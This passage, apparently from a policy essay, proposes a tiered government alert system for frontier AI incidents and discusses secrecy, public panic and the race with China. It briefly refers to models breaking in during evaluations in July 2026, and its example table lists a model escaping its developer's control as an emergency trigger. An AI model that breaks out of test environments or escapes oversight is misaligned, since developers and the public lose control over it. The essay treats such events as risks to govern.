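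The companies' latest agreement does not create an outside authority either. Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legally required audits could give an authority evidence, but someone would still have to declare a level and make companies respond to it.

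The following ladder is an invented example of how the pieces could fit together. Real triggers would need much more detail.

| State | Trigger | What developers do | What government does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None of those below | Report findings and incidents by set deadlines | Combine the evidence and run drills | Does not apply |
| Watch | A top-level finding, or one serious break-in by a model | Check their own systems for the same weakness | Send evaluators within two days | Expires after 30 days unless renewed |
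| Warning | The same failure at two developers, or the theft of a top-level model | Suspend the activity that failed until they have fixed it | Warn likely targets and share fixes | Expires after 14 days unless renewed with reasons |
| Emergency | A model out of its developer's control, or a major attack in progress | Shut down affected systems and preserve records | Lead the response and contact other governments | Only by decision, after checks that the cause is gone |

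The emergency has no expiry date because, as with SAC in November 1962, an automatic step down could be reckless.

A shared alert ladder might have changed how developers responded to the July 2026 break-ins. OpenAI restricted some internet-connected work afterward, but Anthropic did not suspend live internet access for its evaluations until October. A shared watch in July would have required every developer to check its own tests for the same weakness. Anthropic might have found nothing, but it would not have been free to treat the incident as only OpenAI's problem.

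### Secrecy, panic and racing

Companies would object that the best evidence is secret, and details of how a model became more capable could indeed help rivals catch up. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. An authority could likewise let a few trusted assessors see the evidence, then publish the alert state and the required actions. The public would have to take more on trust, which is uncomfortable when, as METR says, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two independent teams of assessors would help, especially if they had to disclose when they disagreed. Companies can also accept some loss of secrecy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*,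 Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would help competitors, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

Judging by the American colour-coded terrorism alerts, panic seems a smaller danger than indifference, but a badly explained warning could still move financial markets or lead people to empty their bank accounts. Most actions at the lower levels are for developers and government staff, so officials could announce a watch much as nuclear plants announce an Alert, stating clearly that the public needs to do nothing. They should also prepare an explanation of the higher states in advance, because news of those could leak, as the 1973 DEFCON order did.

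The hardest objection to answer is that an alert ladder could worsen the race between developers. Rivals might learn from a warning that a breakthrough is possible, and a foreign developer that ignored the ladder could advance while others stopped. The warning would often give rivals little new information, because companies already publish many of these findings. OpenAI's blueprint argues that a lack of shared measurements could make competition worse, presumably because each side then has to guess how far ahead the other is.

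How much pauses erode the American lead depends on how often they happen. Rosen and Covino put China seven to eight months behind the American frontier. A two-week pause would use up about 7% of a seven-month lead, which is tolerable once. But if every mistaken top-level finding caused such a pause, six developers with the error rate above would lose about two weeks a year to false alarms alone. This is a good reason to keep pauses for the higher states and begin with checks, which needn't slow development much. That would not be enough in a real and lasting danger, which might require American developers to stop for longer than their lead. An American authority could not make Chinese developers stop as well, so the ladder would then need an agreement between governments.
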